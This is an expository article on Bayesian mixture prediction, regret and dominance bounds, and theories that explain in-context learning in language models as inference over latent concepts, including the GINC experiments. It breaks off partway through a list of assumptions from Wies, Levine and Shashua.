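# Finite latent-concept mixtures and universal program mixtures as hypothesis classes for prediction

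## Predicting with a weighted mixture of hypotheses

Sequence prediction means estimating the probability of each possible next symbol from the symbols seen so far. The symbols may be coin tosses, daily weather records or the words of a document. A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of candidate explanations, each weighted by its initial plausibility. It averages their forecasts and, as symbols arrive, moves weight towards the explanations that forecast them well. Laplace used a version of this method to estimate the chance that the sun would fail to rise tomorrow, as Hutter (2007) recounts in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. How well the method works depends on which explanations are in the set and how much weight each one gets.

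The choice of hypotheses matters today because of large language models. A model that sees a few examples of a task in its prompt often gets better at the task with no change to its parameters. This is called *in-context learning*. Several theories explain it as Bayesian prediction over a restricted set of possibilities, such as topics, tasks, or the people who might have written the text. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a more general theory of prediction that includes every source a computer program could simulate. Both approaches rely on the same small amount of mathematics.

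### Sources, classes and mixtures

A *source* is a probability distribution over symbol sequences. It assigns a probability to every finite sequence x, and therefore (by division) a probability to each next symbol given the ones before it. The letter μ stands for the source that really generates the data, which the predictor does not know. What the predictor has is a *hypothesis class*, a list of sources that may be finite or infinite, together with a *prior weight* w(ν) for each source ν on the list. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The *mixture* is the weighted average of the whole list:

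ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

To predict with it, one conditions on what has happened so far: the probability of symbol a after sequence x is ξ(xa) / ξ(x).

This looks like a fixed blend of forecasts, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, warn against reading it that way. Work out the division and the forecast turns out to be an average of the members' own next-symbol forecasts, with weights that change as the data come in. These are the *posterior weights*:

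w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

After each new symbol, the mixture multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to the symbol, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Members that assigned the symbol a higher probability than the mixture did gain weight, and those that assigned it a lower probability lose weight.

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The total log loss over a sequence equals minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence. *Regret* is a predictor's total log loss minus that of a comparison source on the same sequence.

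One coin lands heads with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and each has prior weight 1/2. Someone picks one of the coins, tosses it four times and gets heads, heads, tails, heads.

| Toss | Mixture's probability of heads beforehand | Outcome | Mixture's loss (bits) | Second coin's loss (bits) | Weight on second coin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | heads | 1.000 | 0.415 | 0.75 |
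| 2 | 0.625 | heads | 0.678 | 0.415 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.700 | tails | 1.737 | 2.000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | heads | 0.678 | 0.415 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 4.093 | 3.245 | |

The shortcut gives the same answer. The first coin produces this sequence with probability 3/256 and the second with probability 27/256, so the mixture's probability is 15/256 and the posterior weight of the second coin is 27/30, or 0.9. The mixture's regret against the second coin is 4.093 − 3.245, or about 0.85 bits. The mixture predicted the third toss better than the second coin did, because the first coin still had some weight.

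### What dominance guarantees

The regret in that example could never have gone above one bit, whatever the tosses. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w(ν) · ν(x). So the sum is at least as large as that term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every sequence x and every member ν

This property is *dominance*, and nearly everything else follows from it. Take minus the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

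regret against ν = log( ν(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ log( 1 / w(ν) )

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives this one-line proof. The result holds for sequences of any length and from any source, including an opponent who chooses each symbol to maximize the mixture's loss. The mixture's total loss is at most log(1/w) bits more than that of any member, including whichever does best.

The formula for posterior weights shows how far the regret is below its bound. Since ν(x) / ξ(x) equals the posterior weight divided by the prior weight, the regret against a member is the logarithm of the factor by which its weight has grown. After the four tosses that is log(0.9 / 0.5), the same 0.85 bits. A weight cannot exceed 1, so the regret can rise by at most log(1 / 0.9), about 0.15 bits, over all future tosses. The same calculation applies to a prompt. If its examples raise a task's weight from one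 in a million to one half, the regret against that task has reached about 19 of a possible 20 bits and can rise by only about one more.

For a finite class of N members with equal weights, the mixture's extra loss is at most log N. For a million concepts this limit is about 20 bits, and doubling the class to two million adds just one more. The limit can be read as a description length, because the mixture's extra loss is no more than the number of bits needed to identify the right member on a list of all N.

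In an infinite class, some members must get more weight than others, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. One workable scheme gives the i-th member weight 1/(i(i+1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12, and all the weights sum to 1. The penalty for the millionth member, −log₂ of its weight, is then about 40 bits, compared with 20 if a million members shared the weight equally. The weights also depend on the order of the list, which someone has to choose. Hutter argues that equal weights are the only rational choice for two coins with no further information, but that symmetry arguments of this kind typically break down for large classes. Solomonoff made the weight decrease with the length of the shortest program for the source.

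The regret bound compares the mixture ξ with its members. To show that the forecasts are close to the truth, we also need to assume that the class is *well-specified*, meaning that it contains the true source μ. The average regret against μ, taken over the sequences that μ produces, is the *KL divergence* from μ to ξ. This is the expected extra log loss from predicting with ξ when μ is true. The regret on each sequence is at most log(1/w(μ)), so the average is too.

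Two standard facts turn this into a statement about forecasts. The total KL divergence splits into a sum of expected divergences, one for each step. And at each step the squared difference between two forecasts, summed over the possible symbols, is at most ln 2 times their KL divergence in bits. Put together:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2) · log( 1 / w(μ) )

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states the theorem for any finite alphabet and uses natural logarithms, which removes the factor ln 2. The bound does not grow with the length of the sequence. For the two coins, the expected sum of squared errors over an endless run of tosses is at most 0.69. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 about the chance of heads adds 0.02 to the sum (0.01 for heads and 0.01 for tails), so the expected number of tosses with an error larger than 0.1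 is below 35. For a million equally weighted coins, that number is below about 690.

Because the errors have a finite total over infinitely many steps, they must shrink to zero, and with probability one the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ. Ortega and colleagues point out that the posterior weights are not guaranteed to converge on μ without stricter conditions. For example, if two members of the mixture differ only in their first few symbols, later data cannot distinguish them, and both keep a share of the weight forever. This does not harm prediction, but it means that good forecasts from a prompt are not evidence that a model has identified which task it faces.

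Experiments on in-context learning often count right and wrong answers instead of measuring probabilities, so a bound on mistakes is also useful. Suppose the predictor must name one symbol at each step. Hutter shows that the square root of the mixture's expected number of mistakes exceeds the square root for an informed predictor, one that knows μ, by at most the square root of 2 ln(1/w(μ)). With a million equally weighted concepts, that gap is at most about 5.3. If the informed predictor makes no mistakes, the mixture is expected to make fewer than 28. If the informed predictor is expected to make 100, the limit for the mixture is about 233, which is a weak guarantee. At 10,000, the limit is about 11,080, or 11% more.

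### What the bounds leave open

All of these bounds limit totals. In Hutter's words, after a fixed number of observations total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". Suppose a class has two equally weighted members, one that always produces heads and one that produces heads a thousand times and then tails forever. The mixture predicts the first thousand tosses perfectly because its members agree. At toss 1,001 it gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so the full bit of regret that the bounds allow falls on that one step.

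Narrower classes allow stronger bounds. When every member treats the symbols as independent draws from one fixed distribution, as with coin flips, Hutter bounds the expected error at step n itself, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Members of such a class cannot make identical predictions for a thousand steps and then start to differ. Language does not meet this condition, because a document can change direction in its last paragraph.

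The true source may also lie outside the class, as a fair coin would in the example above. The regret bound still holds on every sequence, but it only guarantees performance close to that of the best member, which may predict poorly. The squared-error bound no longer applies.

### Why a trained network would predict as a mixture

A language model can predict with a weighted mixture of hypotheses even though nobody writes a hypothesis class into it. Suppose that each training sequence is generated by first drawing a task ν with probability w(ν) and then drawing the sequence x from ν. The network is given no task labels, only sequences distributed according to the mixture ξ(x) = Σ_ν w(ν)ν(x). Its average log loss on such data is the entropy of ξ, which training cannot reduce, plus the KL divergence from ξ to the network's own distribution. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions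 are equal, so at the ideal optimum the network predicts as the mixture does. When it conditions on a prompt, its forecasts are those of the mixture with updated posterior weights, even though its parameters stay fixed. The training tasks thus serve as the hypothesis class, and their frequencies in the training data serve as the prior weights. The choice of class therefore matters for in-context learning, which "inherits the assumptions encoded by the pretraining mixture" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

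The same argument shows that, of all predictors, the mixture has the lowest weighted average loss over the tasks, so any predictor that beats it on one task must do worse on another.

Reaching the ideal optimum requires a network that can represent the mixture's forecasts and training that finds the parameters to do so. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls it far from clear in advance that neural networks meet either condition. Networks often come close to the exact mixture on small synthetic problems, where researchers can compute it for comparison. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes transformers, the architecture behind current language models, trained on mixtures of regression problems. When the mixture contained two families of problems, the transformer's error closely tracked that of the exact Bayesian mixture as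 examples accumulated, and with enough examples it approached the error of a predictor that knew the true family. A harder test with three families (linear and two kinds of nonlinear regression) gave qualitatively similar results.

It is much less certain whether this carries over to frontier models. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) favour the Bayesian view, but in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* they list limited data, limited expressiveness, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs as reasons why a large model may not behave this way. They expect better models to come closer to the ideal. Nobody knows the true distribution over tasks for frontier models, so nobody can compute the mixture to compare them with. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) takes a sensible approach. It tests a trained network against the Bayesian predictor instead of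 assuming that the two match, and examines how the network responds to controlled changes in the source as well as its average loss.

The effect of a small departure from the ideal predictor depends heavily on the weight of the task. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose average log loss on the training mixture is within η bits of the optimum. Averaged over tasks in their training proportions, the extra squared error is at most (ln 2) · η. On a single task of weight w, however, their upper bound has an additional term of order η/w. For example, on a task with weight one in a million, the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most about 14, but for a predictor a thousandth of a bit short of optimal, the bound rises to about 1,100.

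The loss that term allows can actually occur. Li and Teng construct a bad case from an opening that hardly ever occurs in the training mixture but always occurs in one rare task. Their predictor guesses blindly for many steps after that opening but otherwise forecasts as before. This barely changes the average loss, but the predictor goes wrong every time on the rare task. Applied to Solomonoff's mixture, the construction yields infinitely many sources with a penalty of this order. The paper is a new preprint, and Li and Teng drafted its proofs with AI tools before checking and revising them, so its results should be treated with some caution. The bad case is simple enough to verify by hand, though. Real training need not produce this worst case, but the possibility makes log(1/w) an optimistic figure for a real network on a task that was rare in its training data.

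Dominance and its consequences hold for any countable class, so they give no basis for choosing between a short list of topics and the set of all programs. The proposals differ in which sources the class contains, how much prior weight each source gets, what error bound follows from those weights, and what the mixture predicts for a prompt that no member fits.

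## Hidden Markov models as latent concepts

The best-known account of in-context learning as Bayesian prediction is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The leading example of in-context learning at the time was GPT-3, a language model that could take a few lines such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of worked examples. Xie and colleagues proposed that this ability would appear if every training document had a *latent concept*, an unobserved variable such as a topic or format that stays the same throughout the document. To predict such a document well, a model has to infer its concept from the opening sentences, and it can then do the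 same with the examples in a prompt.

### A hidden Markov model for each concept

A *hidden Markov model* produces text by moving between states that the reader cannot observe and must infer from the words. In each state it emits one token (a word or part of a word), then moves to another state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The *transition matrix* is the table of these probabilities. In a model of short biographies, the states might be name, nationality and occupation, and the matrix would make nationality likely after name and occupation likely after nationality.

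In the theory of Xie and colleagues, a concept θ determines the transition matrix of a hidden Markov model. To generate a document, one draws a concept with probability w(θ) and runs the model with that matrix until the document is long enough. Documents therefore follow the mixture ξ(x) = Σ_θ w(θ) p(x | θ), which has one source for each concept. (Xie and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum, so that concepts can also vary continuously.) They assume that the language model has enough data and capacity to match ξ exactly, so its predictions after a prompt are those of ξ.

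### Why a few-shot prompt is improbable

A prompt consists of n examples and a test input. Each example has k tokens. The first k − 1 are the input ("Albert Einstein was") and the last is the output ("German"). A *delimiter*, such as a line break, separates the examples. All the examples share one concept, the prompt concept θ*, but each example's first hidden state comes from a separate start distribution and does not depend on the state in which the previous example ended.

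Unlike an ordinary biography, which goes on from a person's nationality to their occupation, the prompt jumps from the nationality to another person's name. If each jump had a probability of one in a thousand, ten jumps would multiply the probability of the prompt by 10⁻³⁰.

The low probability of the jumps does not by itself change the posterior weights, because a factor that is equal under every concept cancels. But if the jumps are less improbable under another concept than under θ*, that concept gains weight relative to θ* at every join, and the evidence inside the examples has to outweigh the gain.

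The proof is hard because prompt examples don't meet the usual assumptions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a standard result in statistics showing that posterior weight concentrates around the right parameter value as observations accumulate. The theorem typically assumes that the observations are independent or come from the model itself. Prompt examples are dependent under the pretraining distribution, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. They also don't come from the model, because no concept in the class generates documents that restart after every example.

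The general bound on a mixture's squared error fails here for the same reason. The regret bound against θ* still holds, but θ* also predicts the jumps badly, so that bound alone does not show that the mixture predicts the correct answer.

### The five assumptions

Four of the assumptions keep the joins under control and rule out zero probabilities:

- Only certain hidden states emit the delimiter, and they emit nothing else. A delimiter therefore reveals that the hidden state is one of these, though not which one.
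- Limits apply to how likely a delimiter can be under the rival concepts and how unlikely it can be under θ*, so that the delimiter itself does not point strongly to the wrong concept.
- The start distribution for examples is close to the distribution of states that follow a delimiter in a document with concept θ*. If the most probable answer has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.2, the two distributions may differ by less than 0.1 on any event, a quarter of the margin between the answers.
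- Under θ*, every transition between states has positive probability, every state can begin a document and every token can occur. The prior also covers the whole class.

The remaining assumption is well-specification, which means that the prompt concept θ* belongs to the class. The argument depends on this assumption most, because it shows that the posterior weight moves to θ*, and a concept with zero prior weight always has zero posterior weight. The assumption is weaker than the usual requirement that the class contain the true source, because the class must contain the transition matrix behind the examples but need not contain the process that joins them into a prompt.

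### How weight gathers on the prompt concept

The proof compares θ* with each rival θ. The odds between them after the prompt are

w(θ | prompt) / w(θ* | prompt) = ( w(θ) / w(θ*) ) · exp( n · rₙ(θ) )

Here rₙ(θ) is the natural logarithm of p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*), divided by n. It measures the average evidence per example in favour of the rival θ. If it settles at a negative number, the odds on the rival shrink exponentially. At −0.5, twenty examples reduce them by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

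To find the value rₙ approaches, Xie and colleagues factor the prompt's probability into one term per example. This would be exact if the examples were independent. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state at the delimiter is the only link between what comes before and what comes after. The delimiter narrows that state to a small set, and the assumptions limit the effect of the remaining uncertainty. Treating the examples as independent therefore changes the rival's log-odds by at most a constant, ε_delim, for each join between examples.

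These errors do not average out, since a hundred examples bring about a hundred joins. But the evidence accumulates at the same pace, so the outcome depends on the balance within a single example. As n grows, the average log-ratio for the examples approaches

KL(example ‖ θ*) − KL(example ‖ θ)

The divergence from θ* arises because each example starts artificially. The examples follow θ* after their first hidden state, so this divergence is at most a constant, ε_start. The divergence from θ measures the evidence against the rival and is a sum with one term for each token.

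*Distinguishability* requires this evidence to exceed the errors for every rival:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, with j running from 1 to k

KLⱼ is the expected divergence between the true distribution of the j-th token, given the earlier tokens of the example, and the distribution that θ assigns to it. The error terms are

ε_start = log(1/c₈)

ε_delim = 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃)

A document with concept θ* starts in any given state with probability at least c₈. The probability of moving to a delimiter state is above c₁ under θ* and below c₂ under every other concept. The probability of starting in a delimiter state lies between c₃ and c₄.

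Suppose each example carries 5 bits of evidence against a rival and the error terms add up to 3 bits. The odds on the rival then fall by a factor of at least four per example on average, so ten examples reduce them by a factor of about a million. If the error terms add up to 6 bits, the proof does not guarantee that the examples will be enough, however many there are. Longer examples would help, because each extra token can add evidence while the number of joins stays the same.

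Even with all the weight on θ*, the mixture's forecast for the test input differs slightly from the truth, because the input's first state is drawn from the start distribution. The assumption about that distribution keeps the most probable answer the same. Therefore, under the five assumptions and distinguishability, the mixture's 0-1 error (its share of wrong answers) approaches, as the number of examples grows without limit, the lowest value any predictor could achieve (Theorem 1).

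The theorem concerns only the most probable answer, so the predicted probabilities may remain somewhat wrong. It also gives no error bound for a prompt of a given length, such as five examples. By contrast, when the data come from a member of the class, dominance limits the total error at every length.

### When concepts are too similar

Distinguishability fails if the class contains concepts arbitrarily close to θ*, as it does when transition probabilities vary continuously. The posterior weight may then stay spread over several concepts. Xie and colleagues show that this need not make predictions much worse. For any concept that fails the condition, the divergences over the k tokens of an example add up to at most ε_start + ε_delim, so when examples are long, its predictions on an average token are close to those of θ*.

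But the task tests only the last token, and most of the divergence could fall there. Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming that divergence grows smoothly with the distance between concepts, at comparable rates across token positions. Theorem 3 instead makes the length of the test example random, so that the error averages over positions 2 to k. The prompt examples still all have length k, a mismatch that Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

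In Theorem 3, the error beyond the unavoidable minimum is at most

g⁻¹( (ε_start + ε_delim) / (k − 1) )

with the largest error terms among the concepts that fail the condition, in natural units, and

g(δ) = ½ [ (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + (1 + δ) ln(1 + δ) ]

Theorem 2 has the same form, with an extra factor for how unevenly the divergence grows. Xie and colleagues describe the extra error as falling roughly in proportion to 1/k. For long examples, however, their bound falls more slowly, as 1/√k, because g(δ) is close to δ²/2 when δ is small. If the error terms add up to 1.3 bits, for instance, the bound is about 0.44 for examples of 10 tokens and 0.14 for examples of 91 tokens.

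### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial language called GINC, short for Generative In-Context learning dataset. Each hidden state combines one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each combination. For example, the entity might be Einstein and the property his nationality. Within a document, the entity changes slowly and the property quickly. A concept is a transition matrix for the properties. The training data consisted of 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five equally weighted concepts.

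The prompts contained between 0 and 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each setting. Xie and colleagues counted the most probable token under the prompt concept as the correct answer, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. They trained transformers of three sizes, based on GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one token at a time. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of 10 tokens, the results were:

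| Network | Validation loss, vocabulary 50 | Accuracy, vocabulary 50 | Accuracy, vocabulary 100 | Accuracy, vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 | 67.4% ± 4.7 | 92.8% ± 1.9 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 | 84.6% ± 3.0 | 98.4% ± 0.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 | 88.7% ± 1.6 | 98.1% ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 | 95.8% ± 1.5 | 99.2% ± 1.1 |

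A larger vocabulary makes the task easier, even though it adds possible answers, because fewer hidden states share the same token.

The experiment supports the direction of the theory's predictions more than its numbers. With 100 hidden states, c₈ cannot exceed 1/100, so ε_start is at least 6.6 bits. Leaving ε_delim aside, examples of three tokens would need more than 2.2 bits of evidence per token to satisfy distinguishability. Even for ten tokens, the bound in Theorem 3 would be about 0.91, which is almost no guarantee. The distinguishability condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary. The prompts may also violate the assumption about the start distribution, since all the examples in a prompt begin with the same property, but the networks still learned from them.

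Xie and colleagues stress that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same validation loss. This comparison is weak because the margins of error overlap at a vocabulary size of 50 and the advantage disappears at 150. The LSTM is better evidence that networks with similar loss can differ in accuracy. At a vocabulary size of 50, its loss was slightly worse than that of the larger transformers, yet it was at least 11 percentage points more accurate. Prompts are so unlike the training documents that a network can handle them badly with almost no effect on its average loss. Li and Teng identified the same problem for rare tasks.

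Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may have done well because it works similarly to a hidden Markov model. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that the theory does not explain how a real network could carry out the inference. Computing the exact Bayesian answer takes a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with every example, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They propose instead that the model takes a weighted vote, in which each example's output counts for more when its input resembles the test input. They tested this on a sentiment task with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When they averaged the example labels using the attention weights of individual parts of the network, the result matched the model's answer in up to 89% of cases. That figure is for the best-matching parts,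 and a good deal of agreement would occur by chance because the task has only two possible answers.

The order of the examples is another problem. When the probability of a prompt splits into one factor per example, order can matter only through the joins between examples. Yet rearranging the same four examples changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy on GINC by 10 to 40%. The joins might account for this, or the cause might be that the small network only approximates the exact mixture. In another version of GINC, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and it recovered as more were added. This fits the idea that the unfamiliar prompt structure adds noise, which outweighs the evidence from the examples when there are only a few.

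### Evidence from larger language models

The distinguishability condition adds up evidence from every token in an example, inputs as well as outputs. Xie and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the examples given to GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage. Accuracy was 70.7% with five examples of 500 to 600 characters and 69.8% with five of 200 to 300 characters, even though the test passages were short. The difference is less than one percentage point, so it only slightly supports the claim. Repeating the short examples to make the prompt longer did not help.

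Min and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, described in a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the theory. They tested 12 models with up to 175 billion parameters, replacing the correct outputs in the examples with random ones from the same set of answers. Accuracy fell only slightly. It fell much further, by up to 16 percentage points, when they also replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated news corpus. A method that learned the task from the examples alone would fail with random answers, but a model that has already learned the task can identify it from the kind of input, the possible answers and the format.

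### Removing the concepts, and adding new ones

Xie and colleagues also ran three tests with the 4-layer transformer and a vocabulary of 50, to find out which features of GINC mattered.

In one test, the training data had a single concept, and accuracy stayed flat regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. The Bayesian account predicts this, because the only member of a class has a weight of 1 before and after any prompt.

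In another experiment, the training documents had random transitions. They contained every possible transition between tokens but no concept that persisted throughout, and in-context learning failed. This suggests that in-context learning depends on the long-range coherence of documents. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, found the same failure with random transitions, using data modelled on GINC with up to 30 topics.

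The last test kept the original training data but took the prompts from five new, randomly generated concepts. In-context learning failed here too. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) trained a model closely related to a hidden Markov model on GINC, and its hidden states formed five clusters, one for each concept. With examples of 8 or 10 tokens, it was right at least 95% of the time on familiar concepts, but it also failed on unseen ones. This makes it less likely that the transformer failed because of its own limitations, even though it reached only about 60% on familiar concepts.

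An exact Bayesian predictor would fail in the same way, because it can only shift weight among the five transition matrices in its class, and a new random matrix need not resemble any of them. The failure is therefore consistent with the theory, and it shows how little learning GINC requires. Picking one of five equally likely concepts takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Swaminathan and colleagues' model reached its 95% with no examples in the prompt, from a test input of only seven or nine tokens. They describe in-context learning on GINC as retrieval of a stored concept.

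The result is less informative about networks trained on many more tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models switch between two kinds of Bayesian prediction as task diversity and the amount of training increase. One uses a prior over only the training tasks, and the other uses a prior over the wider distribution they come from. Only the wider prior gives any weight to new tasks. Gong and colleagues also cover unseen topics, without assuming hidden Markov models. When new topics come from the same distribution as the training topics, their bound on the loss includes a term that shrinks as 1/√(KT), where K is the number of training topics and T is the prompt length. With only five topics, that term shrinks slowly as the prompt gets longer.

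### Combining syntax and semantics

GPT-3 could learn some tasks that its training text probably did not contain. The Stanford AI Lab post cites an experiment by Rong in which the model learned, almost perfectly, to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Retrieving a single stored concept does not obviously explain this result.

Xie and colleagues suggest splitting each concept into syntax and semantics. The training text may contain only some combinations of the two, but a model that has learned general operations such as copying and reordering could apply them to new material. In Rong's task, the categories and the operation of swapping labels are familiar, and only their combination is new. A model that learned a thousand syntactic patterns and a thousand meanings could cover a million concepts.

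Swaminathan and colleagues built a model that shows a similar split. They trained it on 13 operations on lists and matrices, such as reversing a list, and tested it on lists of tokens that were absent from the training data. Inference over the stored hidden states failed to find the right operation, because training had never linked those states to the new tokens. The model succeeded when it kept the transition structure and used the prompt to infer which token each state should emit. They conclude that Bayesian inference over stored concepts cannot explain this kind of generalisation. One could still call it Bayesian inference over a larger class, in which any structure can combine with any assignment of tokens.

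This larger class conflicts with the assumption that the language model matches its pretraining distribution exactly. If a combination has zero weight in that distribution, it also has zero weight in the exact mixture, even if its parts are familiar. A network can learn such a combination from a prompt only if it departs from the exact mixture and gives some weight to concepts that its training distribution excludes.

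## What separation between tasks is needed for

The distinguishability condition of Xie and colleagues is not needed for the general limit on a mixture's extra loss, log(1/w), which holds however similar the members of the class are. If two concepts make the same predictions, the mixture predicts equally well with its weight on either.

The separation condition gives two results that the general bound does not. It makes the posterior weight settle on the right concept, and it allows this even when the prompt is a sequence that no concept in the class would generate. Correct predictions do not require identifying the concept, but the mismatch between prompts and training documents is harder to handle without the condition.

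### Identifying a task and predicting well

Suppose a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time have equal prior weight, and someone tosses the fair one. Each toss gives about 0.0003 bits of evidence against the biased coin on average, so it takes about 35,000 tosses to reach odds of a thousand to one. The mixture can predict well long before that, because even with all its weight on the wrong coin, its forecast would be off by only 0.01. If the biased coin landed heads 90% of the time, confusing the two would cause much larger forecast errors, but about 14 tosses would be enough to reach the same odds.

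Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, give an exact formula for this. They consider prompts of τ tokens that come from the mixture itself, so that each concept produces its share of them. The mixture's average log loss per token is then the loss of a predictor that knows the concept, plus

I(prompt; concept) / τ

Here I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that the prompt reveals about which concept produced it. This can't exceed log N bits for N concepts, so the extra loss is at most log(N)/τ per token. For a million concepts and a prompt of 200 tokens, the bound is about 0.1 bits per token.

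The formula has no margin term because the mixture's extra loss is smaller when concepts are similar. For the coins at 50% and 51%, a hundred tosses give less than 0.01 bits of information about which coin is being tossed, so the mixture's total extra loss is also less than 0.01 bits on average.

When a class contains many near-duplicates, log N overstates the extra prediction loss from not knowing the concept. Jeon and colleagues use rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to replace the concept with a rough description that adds at most ε bits per token to the loss. They then count only the bits in the description. Suppose a million tasks fall into a thousand equal groups, and knowing only the group adds 0.01 bits per token. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the bound drops from 0.20 to 0.11 bits per token. The paper also proves a lower bound, usually within a factor of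 two of the upper bound, so the rough description accounts for most of the actual loss.

The formula also suggests why a short prompt can be enough. In the main example, one of N transformers generates each training document. Learning the transformers' parameters takes a lot of data, but every training document contributes to it. The prompt only has to indicate which transformer to use.

Jeon and colleagues call the assumptions of Xie and colleagues "contrived", but their own theorem solves an easier problem. In it, the prompt is a new document from the training distribution, with no artificial joins, so the evidence for the right concept doesn't have to outweigh the mismatch that such joins cause.

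### When the prompt comes from no task

Suppose the right concept θ* covers film reviews that end in a verdict, and a rival θ covers lists of short comments. After a verdict, a document of the first kind jumps to another film with probability 1/256, while a list does so with probability 1/16. Each join in a few-shot prompt therefore gives the rival an advantage of 4 bits. With equal prior weights and ten examples (and ten joins, counting the one before the test input), the typical odds are:

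| Evidence for θ* in each example | Rival's advantage at each join | Net evidence for θ* | Odds after ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | a billion to one for θ* |
| 4.5 bits | 4 bits | 0.5 bits | 32 to one for θ* |
| 3 bits | 4 bits | −1 bit | a thousand to one for the rival |

In the last row, more examples make matters worse because they shift the mixture's weight to the rival. The mixture's log loss is then 4 bits lower than that of θ* at each join and 3 bits higher in each example, so its total is lower. The regret bound still holds, but it applies only to the prompt as a whole. If the 3 extra bits fall on the verdicts, the mixture predicts the verdicts badly even though it predicts the joins well.

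*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses prompts with and without a mismatch, and requires a margin only for those with one. In its model, which includes hidden Markov models as a special case, each output depends on its input, on random noise and on a hidden variable that the concept controls. If the prompt's outputs follow a concept in the class, the mixture's regret per output after t examples is at most log(1/w)/t, and this bound requires no separation between concepts. The regret counts only the outputs, so the bound does require that the inputs not favour a wrong concept. The joins between the film reviews do favour one.

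The next result concerns examples whose outputs have been replaced with wrong ones. Every token is assumed to have a probability of at least c₀ in every context, so a wrong output can shift the odds towards a rival task by up to 2 log(1/c₀) bits. The proof requires the KL divergence for each input-output pair to exceed this amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₀ can be at most 1/50,000, so the required divergence is at least 31 bits.

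Two tasks with the same inputs and different one-token outputs cannot meet this margin, because a single token provides at most log(1/c₀) bits. This failure is reasonable, since no method can identify the task from the prompt if only the outputs could distinguish the tasks and all of them may be wrong.

Even for tasks that meet the margin, the guarantee is weak. The error term shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of examples t, and more slowly for longer inputs. With inputs of 20 tokens and 50 bits of evidence per pair, it takes about 11,000 examples to reduce this term to 5%, ignoring other constants.

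The mismatch also matters when training is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues' bound for that case multiplies the training error by κ, an upper limit on how many times more common any prompt is in few-shot use than in the training text. With ten jumps like those in the biography prompt, κ can be as large as 10³⁰.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest how a transformer might do the averaging, an explanation Han and colleagues had found missing from the Bayesian account. For a simple linear task, a modified form of attention computes the Bayesian average exactly. Standard attention gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as the number of examples goes to infinity.

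### Finite numbers of examples

Xie and colleagues' main theorem only describes the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a result for a finite number. It has the standard "probably approximately correct" form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by no more than ε, once the training set and the prompt are large enough. The training distribution can be any mixture of tasks that meets these conditions:

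- Every task has a prior weight of at least c₃.
- Every token has a probability above c₂ in every context, under every task.
- The text before a line break changes the probability of the text after it by at most a factor of 1/c₁, under any one task.
- The most probable answer leads every other answer by at least 4(1 − c₁²).
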